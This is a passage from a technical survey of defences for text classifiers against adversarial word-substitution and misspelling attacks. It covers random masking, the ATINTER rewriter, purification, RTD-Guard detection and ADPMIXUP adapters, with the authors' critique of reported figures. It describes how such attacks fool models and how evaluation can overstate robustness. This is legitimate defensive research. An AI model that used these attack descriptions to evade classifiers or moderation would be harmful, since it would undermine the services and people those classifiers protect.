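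*MaskPure* (2024) also combines random masking with a language model that fills the gaps. Its results on AG News show no advantage over RanMASK in certification. *MaskPure* calls its certificates more efficient because they reach their largest size at a masking rate of 60% instead of 90%, but that size is two words, and RanMASK's published limit at 60% is also two, with higher clean accuracy.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) covers worst-case limits for language models that are too large to retrain. It presents DiffTextPure, one version of which masks each token independently with a fixed probability. If an attack changes *r* tokens, the share of copies in which all of them are masked is that probability raised to the power *r*, as with CERT-ED's deletions. This makes long attacks hard to defend against. To hide all 20 tokens of a jailbreak suffix in more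 than half of the copies, DiffTextPure would have to mask about 97% of the tokens, leaving the model to judge the request from the remaining 3%.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents rather than classify them. Attackers of these models change a few words in a document to move it up the list.

### Why certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ

Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for changes within the certified limit. Accuracy under attack is measured against one particular attack, and a better attack might lower it. Certificates also assume that a changed word flips the vote of every copy it appears in, while real changes flip only some of those votes. With CERT-ED at 90% deletion, RoBERTa kept 54% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, even though the median certificate covers only two edits.

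An attack can also push accuracy below the certified figure by making changes that the certificate doesn't cover. Ye and colleagues write that SAFER's accuracy under attack on IMDB must be at least 87.35%, but this holds only for attacks that use the listed synonyms. Hoang and colleagues measured 50.5% accuracy for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler, which uses its own synonyms. Their separately trained model may account for some of the gap, but the difference in synonyms is the more obvious reason.

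Voting can make a defence look stronger than it is by hiding information from the attacker. If all the copies agree, the vote share often stays at 100% after the attacker changes a word, so the attacker learns no more than from the predicted label alone. Zeng and colleagues showed this by averaging the copies' underlying scores instead of counting votes. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack.

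| Method | Counting votes | Averaging scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |

With 5% of words masked, RanMASK can't certify its predictions against even one changed word. Yet it appears more robust than with 90% masked when it combines predictions by voting, and less robust when it averages them. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging for researchers analysing a defence, and voting for services in use, where withholding information from attackers is an advantage.

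Time limits can inflate accuracy under attack too. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, every attack with Clare, which inserts words as well as replacing them, ran out of time against both RanMASK and CERT-ED, so the reported accuracies of 91.2% and 93.2% are the clean accuracies.

Sample Shielding's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether it is recorded during the attacker's search or after the final text is submitted. Rusert and Srinivasan assume that the attacker has a local copy of the classifier and the defence, searches there, and submits only the final text to the website. On IMDB with BERT, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 18% on the local copy, but accuracy was 80% when the website drew fresh random samples of the same altered texts. On AG News, the two figures were 48% and 81%. As with SHIELD, many of the recorded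 successes were lucky draws. An attacker could check each candidate several times on the local copy and submit only texts that reliably fool the classifier. The higher figures apply to an attacker who doesn't make that check.

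## Rewriting or flagging the input before classification

Random masking removes an attacker's changes only by chance, and it also hides much of the text the attacker didn't change. A program that runs before the classifier can instead try to undo the changes, or to detect altered texts and flag them for the owner.

Spelling correction is the simplest way to undo an attack. The word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2019 builds on ScRNN, a semi-character recurrent neural network. ScRNN represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, ignoring their order, so "delicious" and "dleicious" have the same representation. A missing or mistyped letter changes the representation slightly, and the network uses the neighbouring words to predict which dictionary word the writer meant. If the network doesn't recognise a word, the program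 can leave it unchanged, replace it with a neutral word, or pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary.

ScRNN handles only character changes. If an attacker replaces "delicious" with "flavoursome", every word in the text is still spelled correctly, so the recogniser has nothing to correct.

### How ATINTER learns to undo an attack

ATINTER, the rewriter by Gupta and colleagues, also defends against attacks that change words. It uses T5, a pretrained language model that reads one text and writes another. The main version has 220 million parameters, twice as many as the frozen BERT classifier it protects.

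To get training examples, Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler over the classifier's whole training set. They kept the finished adversarial texts and also every intermediate text, in which the attack had changed some words but not yet the label. The invented restaurant review would produce three training pairs:

| Input to the rewriter | Text it should write |
|---|---|
| The pasta was delicious and the waiter friendly | the same text |
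| The pasta was flavoursome and the waiter friendly | The pasta was delicious and the waiter friendly |
| The pasta was flavoursome and the waiter amicable | The pasta was delicious and the waiter friendly |

Write *x* for the original text, *x̂₁* to *x̂ₖ* for the texts after each successive change, and *T* for the rewriter. The training objective is then

$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \;\text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, k, \qquad T(x) = x$$

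Gupta and colleagues include the intermediate texts because each already lowers the score for the correct label. Including them should also help while an attack is in progress. If the rewriter turns "flavoursome" back into "delicious", the attacker sees no fall in the score and has no reason to keep the change.

The classifier affects the training data, because TextFooler queries it to choose the changes, but it is not part of the training objective. T5 learns to reproduce the original wording whether or not a given word matters to the label, so one rewriter could plausibly serve several classifiers.

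The objective also contains a conflict that more training can't remove. If an honest reviewer wrote "The pasta was flavoursome and the waiter amicable", the rewriter should leave it alone, but if an attack produced the same sentence, the rewriter should change it. With only the text as input, it can't distinguish the two cases and can only learn which is more likely.

### ATINTER compared with six alternatives

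Gupta and colleagues tested ATINTER in the same experiments on BERT in which SHIELD did poorly. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts that were still classified correctly after the attack, averaged over the five attacks. ADFAR trains a detector for adversarial texts and randomly alters only the texts the detector flags, but it also retrains the classifier.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MNLI | AGNews |
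|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 25.5% | 6.2% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 23.8% | 8.0% | 47.1% |
| SHIELD | 16.7% | 19.7% | 8.4% | 47.6% |
| SAFER | 21.1% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 42.9% |
| Sample Shielding | 19.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| ADFAR | 25.9% | 24.1% | 11.0% | 56.7% |
| ATINTER | 29.4% | 32.9% | 13.3% | 67.6% |

ATINTER comes first on three datasets. On MNLI, Sample Shielding preserves a much larger share of correct predictions under attack, but it lowers clean accuracy from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Multiplying each method's share by its clean accuracy gives an accuracy under attack of 10.1% for Sample Shielding and 11.1% for ATINTER, so ATINTER is slightly ahead there too.

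ATINTER also changes clean accuracy much less than SHIELD does. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on SST-2, 0.5 on MNLI and 0.2 on AGNews, and rose by 0.1 on MR.

These gains still leave most texts open to attack, except on AGNews. Accuracy under attack rises from about 19% to 27% on SST-2 and from 5% to 11% on MNLI. The comparison is a little unfair to SAFER, which Gupta and colleagues ran with 30 synonym candidates instead of the original 100 because the full version was too slow.

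Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later tested ATINTER in *DiffuseDef*. On AG News, they measured its accuracy as 68% under TextFooler and 59% under TextBugger, close to the 69% and 61% calculated from Gupta and colleagues' figures. On IMDB, which Gupta and colleagues did not use, accuracy was only 25% under TextFooler and 15% under TextBugger, compared with about 8% under either attack without a defence. IMDB reviews are several times longer than the texts in the original experiments, so the rewriter has more changes to find. All of the ATINTER results under attack in *DiffuseDef* are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 texts, so each could easily be off by several points.

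### Unseen attacks, other classifiers and other tasks

ATINTER protects much better against TextFooler, the attack that supplied its training texts, than against attacks it had not seen. Averaged over the four datasets, it raised the share of texts that withstood TextFooler by 24.9 points. The gains against the four unseen attacks were 11.6 points for PWWS, 9.8 for TextBugger, 8.3 for DeepWordBug and 1.0 for BAE.

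The gain against DeepWordBug is encouraging because the rewriter was trained only on synonyms, not misspellings. T5 probably learned enough about spelling during pretraining to repair some of them.

Gupta and colleagues think that ATINTER does poorly against BAE because BAE's gap-filling model chooses replacements differently from TextFooler. BAE's replacements can also change the meaning, as in one of their examples, where "The government made a quick decision" becomes "The doctor made a quick decision". Even a perfect rewriter could not restore the original, because nothing in the new sentence points to the government.

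Gupta and colleagues then took the rewriter they had trained for BERT on SST-2 and used it elsewhere without further training. The table gives the share of texts that withstood TextFooler.

| Classifier and dataset | No defence | SST-2 rewriter | Rewriter trained for that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.0% | 25.1% | – |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 2.9% | 17.8% | – |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 4.2% | 19.0% | – |
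| BERT, MR | 10.7% | 29.3% | 21.1% |
| BERT, AGNews | 18.2% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| BERT, MNLI | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.1% |

The rewriter transfers well between classifiers. RoBERTa gained 20 points, slightly more than BERT itself, so an owner who switches to another classifier for the same task could probably keep the rewriter.

Transfer between tasks is less reliable. On MR, a rewriter trained on SST-2 did better than one trained on MR itself, most likely because both datasets contain film reviews and SST-2 has about six times as many examples. On AGNews, the SST-2 rewriter achieved less than a quarter of the gain of one trained on AGNews, and on MNLI it achieved almost no gain. All these tests used TextFooler, so they don't show how well the rewriter would work against an unseen attack on a new task.

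Larger rewriters work much better. On SST-2, an average of 20.4% of texts withstood the five attacks without a defense. Rewriting with T5 raised this to 21.9% with 60 million parameters, 29.4% with 220 million, 37.8% with 770 million and 45.9% with 3 billion. The largest model did especially well against misspellings, raising resistance to DeepWordBug from 18.6% to 54.8%, but it is more than 25 times the size of the classifier.

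Gupta and colleagues also trained T5 without using any attack. They took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words at random with words of similar meaning, and trained T5 to restore the originals. This training alone raised the share of SST-2 texts that withstood TextFooler from 4.8% to 9.6%. Adding it before the usual training raised the share from 24.0% to 26.5%. Training on random substitutions evidently helps somewhat, but most of ATINTER's protection comes from training on the words that an actual attack chooses.

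### Masking words and filling them in again

Purification methods try to remove an attacker's changes by altering the text at random and then repairing it. The idea comes from image classification, where a program adds noise to a picture and a generative model removes it. Purification needs no examples of attacks, because it doesn't have to identify which words the attacker changed.

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts this approach to text. The program makes ten copies of the text, masks random words in each and inserts extra masks between words. BERT then fills all the masks, and the program averages the classifier's scores over the ten repaired copies.

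In the main version, one BERT model both fills the masks and classifies the text. Li, Song and Qiu train it for both jobs at once and include adversarial training with shifted word vectors, so the base model isn't frozen. They acknowledge that this version is not plug-and-play.

In a separate experiment on 100 IMDB reviews, most of the benefit was available without retraining the classifier. Plain BERT had an accuracy of 10% under a version of TextFooler limited to 12 synonyms per word. Purification with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier and an unmodified BERT to fill the masks raised this to 72%. Joint training increased it to 76%, and adversarial training to 86%.

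The ten copies matter more than the retraining. With only one repaired copy, the version with an ordinary classifier fell from 72% to 20%. Using more than ten copies did not help. Li, Song and Qiu suggest that more copies make the average scores smoother, which lets the attacker detect small differences between synonyms. If so, part of the protection comes from random variation in the scores, as with AdvFooler.

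MaskPure keeps the classifier unchanged and trains only a separate BERT model to fill in masked words, using ordinary texts from the same dataset. It makes 11 copies of each input and masks 30% of the words in each copy. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 16.5% to 84.0% and under DeepWordBug attacks from 37.1% to 87.8%, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of plain BERT's.

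As with SAFER and RanMASK, much of that gain depends on hiding scores from the attacker. The figures above are for a version that returns 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others. Accuracy under TextFooler was 69.3% when the program returned vote shares instead, and 53.5% when it returned average scores. *MaskPure* gives no result for plain BERT with its scores hidden in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the 84.0% an owner could get by hiding the scores without purifying. For a service that has to return useful scores, the 53.5% is the better guide to what purification adds.

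### Removing noise from the internal representation

DiffuseDef repairs the model's internal representation instead of the words. Li, Zhou and colleagues first train the whole classifier with an existing adversarial training method, such as FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB. They then freeze the classifier and train an additional layer, the denoiser, which sits between the rest of the network and the prediction head.

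For the second stage, the program takes the representation *h* of a clean text and mixes it with Gaussian noise *ε*:

$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, h + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \varepsilon$$

As the step number *t* increases, *ᾱ_t* falls, so *h_t* contains less of the original representation and more noise. The denoiser learns to predict *ε* from *h_t* and *t*, without training on any attacked texts.

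When a text arrives, the program makes ten copies of its representation and adds one step of noise to each, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The denoiser then removes noise over five steps, which is more than the program added. The extra steps make sense if the attack has also shifted the representation in a way that resembles noise. The program averages the ten results and passes the average to the prediction head. Only the small denoiser runs ten times, while RanMASK and MaskPure run the whole classifier on every copy.

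On AG News, BERT trained with FreeLB++ had an accuracy of 54.7% under TextFooler, and adding DiffuseDef's denoiser raised it to 84.5%. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 82.1%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. DiffuseDef adds one layer and greatly improves robustness for a classifier that has already had adversarial training. The owner of an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it first to get these results.

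### Asking a large language model to rewrite the text

A prompted language model can rewrite texts without any training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. BERT classified 19.4% of the altered texts correctly before rewriting and 81.3% afterwards.

The main prompt, however, includes the text's correct label and asks for a new sentence that the classifier will assign to it. A working defence can't do this, because the correct label is what the classifier is there to find. Moraffah and colleagues also tried a prompt without the instruction to produce the correct label. It reached 78%, and they conclude that the method works when the label is unknown. When they asked only for a paraphrase and supplied no label, accuracy was 52.7%. This is the safest guide to what an owner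 could expect from GPT-3.5, and it is still a large improvement on 19.4%.

The attack was also easier to defend against than in the other experiments, because GPT-3.5 rewrote finished adversarial texts and TextFooler could not search for changes that would survive the rewriting. The next table compares the four purification methods, but the groups used different attack settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The first number in each cell is for plain BERT.

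| Method | What its owner trains | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Adversarial Purification | classifier and mask filler together | AG News | 92.0% → 90.6% | 19.4% → 34.9% |
| | | IMDB | 94.1% → 93.0% | 2.8% → 51.0% |
| MaskPure, scores hidden | mask filler | AG News | 95.9% → 95.6% | 16.5% → 84.0% |
| | | IMDB | 92.7% → 94.0% | 0.9% → 64.0% |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | classifier, then denoiser | AG News | 94.4% → 94.8% | 10.2% → 84.5% |
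| | | IMDB | 93.3% → 94.4% | 7.7% → 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrase only | nothing | AG News | not reported | 19.4% → 52.7% |

MaskPure's IMDB results come from only 100 reviews. None of these experiments used an attack designed with purification in mind.

### When a rewriter changes the meaning of a text

A program that rewrites every text will sometimes change what an honest author meant. In one example from Moraffah and colleagues, the original news item reported that consumer prices fell because a rise in energy costs had reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", and GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labelled the result as business news with 99.9% confidence, although the text now gave the opposite cause.

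That error is harmless for a topic classifier as long as the service shows readers the original text and uses the rewritten version only to choose a label. It would matter more in a task like MNLI, where the label depends on whether one sentence contradicts another.

Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on texts that haven't been attacked, gives a rough measure of the damage done by rewriting. Li, Song and Qiu found that plain BERT classified 94% of their 100 IMDB reviews correctly. After one round of masking and filling, this fell to 92% if the program only replaced words, and to 87% if it also inserted new ones. Averaging over ten repaired copies brought accuracy back to 94%, presumably because different copies contain different errors. ATINTER writes only one version of each text, so it can't average out errors this way, but it has learned to leave ordinary texts alone.

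How much a rewriter lowers clean accuracy depends partly on the kind of text it was trained on. On AGNews, BERT lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy with the rewriter trained for that dataset and 1.1 points with the one trained for film reviews. Anyone who reuses a rewriter from another task should therefore test it on clean text first. Gupta and colleagues give similar advice for toxicity and hate speech detection, which they didn't test.

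Clean accuracy can also understate the damage from rewriting, because it measures only the net change in correct labels. A fall of 0.4 points might mean that rewriting made 0.4% of the classifier's labels wrong, or that it made 2.4% wrong and corrected another 2%. Clean accuracy also misses changes of meaning that don't change the label, as in the news item about energy costs. Measuring those changes would require people to compare honest texts with their rewritten versions, and none of these papers reports such a comparison. Moraffah and colleagues don't report clean accuracy with GPT-3.5 in front of the classifier either, so the effect of their method on honest texts is unknown.

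### Detecting replaced words with RTD-Guard

A detector avoids most of this problem because it only flags text and doesn't change it. RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2026, flags text using ELECTRA, an existing language model, without further training.

ELECTRA's original training happens to resemble an attack. One model masks about 15% of the words in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses only the discriminator, in four steps:

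1. The discriminator estimates, for each word or piece of a word, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious words.
3. It submits the original text and the masked text to the classifier, and squares the difference between the two scores for the label that the original text received.
4. It flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. The default is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the score.

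In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a news item says that a police force's "fraud squad chief" was the target of an email scam. The classifier labels it science and technology with a score of 0.97. An attack changes the phrase to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label becomes world news with a score of 0.54. The discriminator picks out most of the new phrase. After the program masks those words, the classifier returns science and technology with a score of 0.96. The score for world news must therefore be at most 0.04, so the squared difference between its scores before and after masking is at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

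This works partly because attack software stops as soon as the label changes. The altered text usually lies just beyond the boundary between two labels, and removing a few of the attacker's words is enough to move it back.

Zhu and colleagues also explain why the discriminator works better than searching for the words that matter most to the classifier. In an unaltered restaurant review, such a search would mask "delicious", the score would fall sharply, and the program would raise a false alarm. The discriminator instead picks out words that don't fit their context. In unaltered texts, these are mostly names and rare words, which seldom determine the label.

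Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on texts from AG News, IMDB and Yelp that four word-level attacks had altered to fool BERT. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and meaning. The table gives the share of attacked texts that each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp | Frequency method, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
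| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 91.0% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 65.0% |
| TF-adj | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 64.1% |

The last column is for FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks how the score changes. Like RTD-Guard, it needs only a few queries, and no attacked texts or access to the classifier's internals. On AG News, RTD-Guard caught 33 percentage points more of the texts altered by BAE, the attack that ATINTER barely affected, than FGWS did. A discriminator can apparently detect even a well-chosen replacement, although the original word may be impossible to recover.

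RTD-Guard also did better than several detectors that read the classifier's internals or query it once per word. It had the best scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, all except TF-adj on IMDB. In all 12, a randomly chosen attacked text had at least a 96% chance of receiving a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unattacked one.

RTD-Guard adds a modest but not negligible delay. It took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news items, about four times as long as the 8.9 seconds BERT took alone, though Zhu and colleagues call it only marginally slower. Using a discriminator with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million reduced the time to 28.8 seconds and caught 91% to 96% of the attacked news items.

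### Attacks outside RTD-Guard's threat model

RTD-Guard's threat model covers only word-level attacks. Zhu and colleagues leave out misspellings because spell-checkers often catch them, and sentence-level attacks because they succeed less often and preserve meaning poorly.

An owner who relies on RTD-Guard would therefore need another defence against DeepWordBug and the misspellings in TextBugger. The discriminator might well detect a misspelled word, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. A recogniser like ScRNN could correct the spelling first, but it would add another possible source of errors.

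Paraphrases are harder to defend against. SCPNA rewrites the whole sentence, so there may be no single word that looks out of place, and masking five words may not restore the original label. RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator for the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on multilingual input.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts, 1% of which are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of legitimate texts. The detector would flag 90 attacks and 495 legitimate texts.

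| | Attacks | Honest texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged texts, or about 15%, are attacks. If half of all texts were attacks, as in a balanced test set, about 95% of the texts the same detector flagged would be attacks. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, less than 2% of the flagged texts would be.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, RTD-Guard would flag 990 of the 9,900 honest texts along with about 98 of the attacks, so about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many attacks it catches at lower false-alarm rates. A detector that catches 90% of attacks could flag no more than 0.9% of honest texts if half of its alarms are to be correct.

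Whether this is acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged texts. Blocking all 585 would stop 90 attacks but also block 495 texts from honest authors. Sending them to human moderators would mean reading six or seven texts for each attack found, which might be practical for a comment section but would not be for a large email provider.

The service could also keep the label that the classifier gives to the masked text, as in the example of the email scam. This would take little extra computation, but it could mislabel honest texts. RTD-Guard flags an honest text when masking five words changes the classifier's score a lot, so the honest texts it flags are the ones that masking is most likely to mislabel.

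## Mixing small adapters trained on known attacks

A service that flags a text as a possible attack still has to classify it. RTD-Guard hides the suspicious words, but a classifier could instead process the text with weights trained on earlier attacks. In *Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, Nguyen and Le (2024) do this with a method called ADPMIXUP. They keep the large model frozen, train one adapter on clean texts and one on the texts from each known attack, and compute a new mix of the adapters for each input. When a new attack appears, the owner trains one more adapter without changing the others.

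Adapters may help a little even when they aren't trained on attacked texts. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) trained only adapters on the task's data and report better adversarial robustness, although the training scheme they describe doesn't involve attacks.

Le also led the work on SHIELD, which, like ADPMIXUP, changes the mixture from text to text. SHIELD runs all its heads and mixes their scores, while ADPMIXUP mixes the weights and then runs the resulting model. ADPMIXUP adds no noise, so the same text always gets the same answer.

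### How uncertainty sets the mixture

Write *θ₀* for the frozen weights, *Δ_clean* for the adapter trained on clean texts and *Δ_adv* for the one trained on attacked texts. The model that labels the text *x* has the weights

$$\theta(x) = \theta_0 + \beta(x)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta(x))\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

The coefficient *β* is the clean adapter's share of the mixture. When *β* is 1, the model uses only the clean adapter, and when it is 0, only the attack adapter. With several known attacks, the mixture includes an adapter for each.

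Nguyen and Le set *β* from the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. If the model gives label *c* the probability *p_c*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With two labels, a prediction of 99% has an entropy of about 0.06, a prediction of 80% has 0.50, and an even split has 0.69, the maximum. The method assumes that the clean adapter is confident about clean texts and unsure about attacked ones. It therefore measures where the new text's entropy falls in the range that the clean adapter produces on clean texts:

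$$\beta_{\text{clean}} = \frac{H_{\max} - H(x)}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

Suppose that range runs from 0.05 to 0.65 and a new text has an entropy of 0.50. The clean adapter's estimate is (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.25. The attack adapter gives a second estimate from its own entropy. This estimate should rise with entropy instead of falling, because the attack adapter ought to be most confident about texts like those it trained on. If the second estimate is 0.35, averaging the two gives *β* = 0.30.

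The model then uses a weighted average of the adapters, 30% clean and 70% attack. For example, a weight that is 0.10 in the clean adapter and −0.20 in the attack adapter becomes 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.11. The program has to run the text through the separate adapters before it can run the mixed model, so labeling each text takes several passes.

### Why whole models mix badly

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can destroy what both have learned. For example, a network might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but their average, (0, 0), turns every input into 0.

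If *a* is frozen at 2 and only *b* differs, at 3 in one network and 4 in the other, the networks multiply by 6 and 8. The network with the average *b*, 3.5, multiplies by 7, exactly halfway between. Real adapters sit in many layers, so mixing them isn't this exact, but the frozen weights keep the two versions of the model close together.

Model Soup, which averages the weights of whole fine-tuned models, has the first problem. Nguyen and Le mixed a RoBERTa model trained on clean texts with one trained on TextFooler's texts for RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On clean texts, the clean model was 85.2% accurate and the attack model 52.7%. An equal mixture of the two was 52.7% accurate, no better than the attack model alone.

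An earlier version of the paper describes no rule for changing *β* from text to text, so it helps separate the effect of the adapters from that of the entropy rule. The table gives RoBERTa's average over the five tasks, with TextFooler as the known attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model Soup, earlier version | 90.3% | 53.8% |
| Mixed adapters, earlier version | 90.7% | 60.7% |
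| Adversarial training, earlier version | 90.1% | 64.1% |
| ADPMIXUP with the entropy rule | 91.6% | 69.5% |

Replacing whole models with adapters raised accuracy on attacked texts by about 7 points, with almost the same clean accuracy, but the method still did worse than ordinary adversarial training. The entropy rule seems to have raised it above adversarial training, although other details may have changed between versions.

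Mixing weights alone doesn't make a model robust. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) describes merging whole language models with different skills, such as mathematics and programming, in random proportions. Under DeepWordBug, the random proportions increased the relative loss of performance in three of four comparisons and reduced it in the other. In the worst case, a merged mathematics and programming model lost 37% of its SST2 score under attack instead of 12%. ADPMIXUP's benefit must therefore come from what the attack adapter has learned and from using it on the right texts.

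### Transfer to unseen attacks

Nguyen and Le tested BERT and RoBERTa on five binary classification tasks. Three were RTE and the film reviews of SST2 and IMDB. The other two were MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same, and QNLI, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question. Four of the six attacks change words: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the particle swarm attack. The other two are DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which Nguyen and Le, like the SHIELD paper, count as character attacks.

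The transfer experiments train on one attack and test on another. The next table averages the results over the five tasks and over the pairs of attacks in each group. "No defence" is a model trained only on clean texts.

| Known → unseen attack | Model | No defence | Adversarial training | ADPMIXUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word → character | RoBERTa | 59.2% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| | BERT | 50.6% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
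| Character → word | RoBERTa | 49.7% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| | BERT | 50.0% | 56.4% | 63.5% |
| Word → another word attack | RoBERTa | 48.5% | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| | BERT | 50.0% | 55.2% | 60.3% |

The two word-to-word rows are harder to compare with each other than the other rows are, because they cover six pairs of attacks for RoBERTa and eight for BERT. ADPMIXUP beats adversarial training by 3 to 7 points in every row and also keeps more clean accuracy. When the known attack was a word attack, RoBERTa's clean accuracy averaged 91.6% with ADPMIXUP, 89.7% with adversarial training and 91.7% with no defence.

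For both models, the gain over no defence is larger when adapters trained on character attacks are tested on word attacks than the reverse. TextBugger, one of the character attacks, also uses near-synonyms, and the undefended models started lower on word attacks, which left more room to improve.

Despite these averages, both ADPMIXUP and adversarial training sometimes did worse than no defence. On QNLI, BERT with no defence labelled 64.9% of the swarm attack's texts correctly. ADPMIXUP with an adapter trained on BAE's texts labelled 42.8% correctly, and adversarial training on BAE labelled 41.0% correctly. On the same task, both methods also did worse than no defence on PWWS and TextBugger texts after training on BAE. Training on one attack can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to another, even with separate adapters.

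### More known attacks

RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts rises from 65.7% when the adapters are trained on one known word-level attack to 68.0% with two and 69.1% with three. The test texts always come from an attack the adapters haven't seen. The paper's text gives these accuracies as 65.8%, 66.8% and 68.6%, but its table lists those figures for a different model, which was trained only on attacked texts and is almost useless on clean ones.

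Clean accuracy in the same table is 91.6%, 89.6% and 91.6%. The 89.6% figure, for two attacks, may be an error, because the results for the separate tasks average 91.4% in one test and 91.7% in the other when TextFooler and PWWS are the known attacks.

Adversarial training handles additional attacks less well than ADPMIXUP. RoBERTa's average accuracy on clean texts after adversarial training falls from 89.7% with one known word-level attack to 86.1% with three. This drop is the strongest evidence in the results for keeping the adapters separate. An adversarially trained model has to fit clean texts and every kind of attacked text with a single set of weights, while ADPMIXUP can still rely mostly on the clean adapter when a text looks ordinary.

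The gain on attacked texts is smaller, at 3.4 points from adding adapters for two more attacks. All four word-level attacks replace words with plausible alternatives, so the second and third adapters may add little to what the first has learned. The experiments with several known attacks don't test whether three word-level adapters would protect against misspellings, or whether any number of adapters would protect against paraphrases.

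### Attacked texts made in advance

Nguyen and Le generated the attacked texts once, against the original model, and used the same texts to test every defence, so no attack ever queried ADPMIXUP. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) calls this static evaluation, as opposed to targeted evaluation, in which the attack produces new texts for each model under test. Nguyen and Le state which kind they used, but the 2020 paper warns that papers often don't, and that this has led to conflicting conclusions.

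A static test is much easier to pass than the targeted evaluation in the SHIELD experiments, because the attacker in a static test chose the words to fool a different model. RoBERTa's 69.5% with ADPMIXUP therefore can't be compared with the 46% it reached with SHIELD on film reviews, even though both look like accuracy under attack.

SHIELD would also do badly on a static test for reasons unrelated to its value in use. In an example from Le and colleagues, an attacker's best move is to misspell "dirty" as "dirrty", but SHIELD's varying scores lead the attacker to misspell "people" instead, which does less damage. A text made in advance already contains "dirrty", so SHIELD can't mislead the attacker's search, and only the differences between its heads could help. A fair comparison would run the same attacks against both defended models, with the same limits on queries and changed words.

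Results for undefended models give some idea of how much easier the static test is. Wang and Lin (2025) attacked an undefended RoBERTa directly on SST2 in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*.

| Attack on SST2 | RoBERTa attacked directly | RoBERTa on texts made in advance |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 7.8% | 42.4% |
| TextBugger | 31.5% | 60.3% |

The second column is from Wang and Lin and the third is from Nguyen and Le. Neither model had a defence, yet the two columns differ by about 30 points or more. On the same TextFooler texts, ADPMIXUP scored 58.9%, a gain of 16.5 points over no defence. The model without adapters therefore scored 42.4%, which is more than half of ADPMIXUP's score.

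The two columns may also involve different sizes of RoBERTa. Wang and Lin used the base version. The earlier version of Nguyen and Le's paper names the base version as the target of the attacks but lists training settings for the large one. A model should score 0% on a set of attacks that all fooled it. If they generated the texts against the smaller model and tested the larger, that would explain why an undefended model still got so many right. Including failed attacks in the set would also raise the score.

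Static results describe one real situation, in which an attacker prepares texts on some other classifier and submits them without checking. They don't show what happens when the attacker can query the protected service, as in the black-box setting of the other main experiments.

### What the attack-trained models may have learned

Some of the accuracy on attacked texts probably reflects patterns in the test sets rather than robustness. The clearest signs are in Nguyen and Le's results for models trained only on attacked texts, without any mixing.

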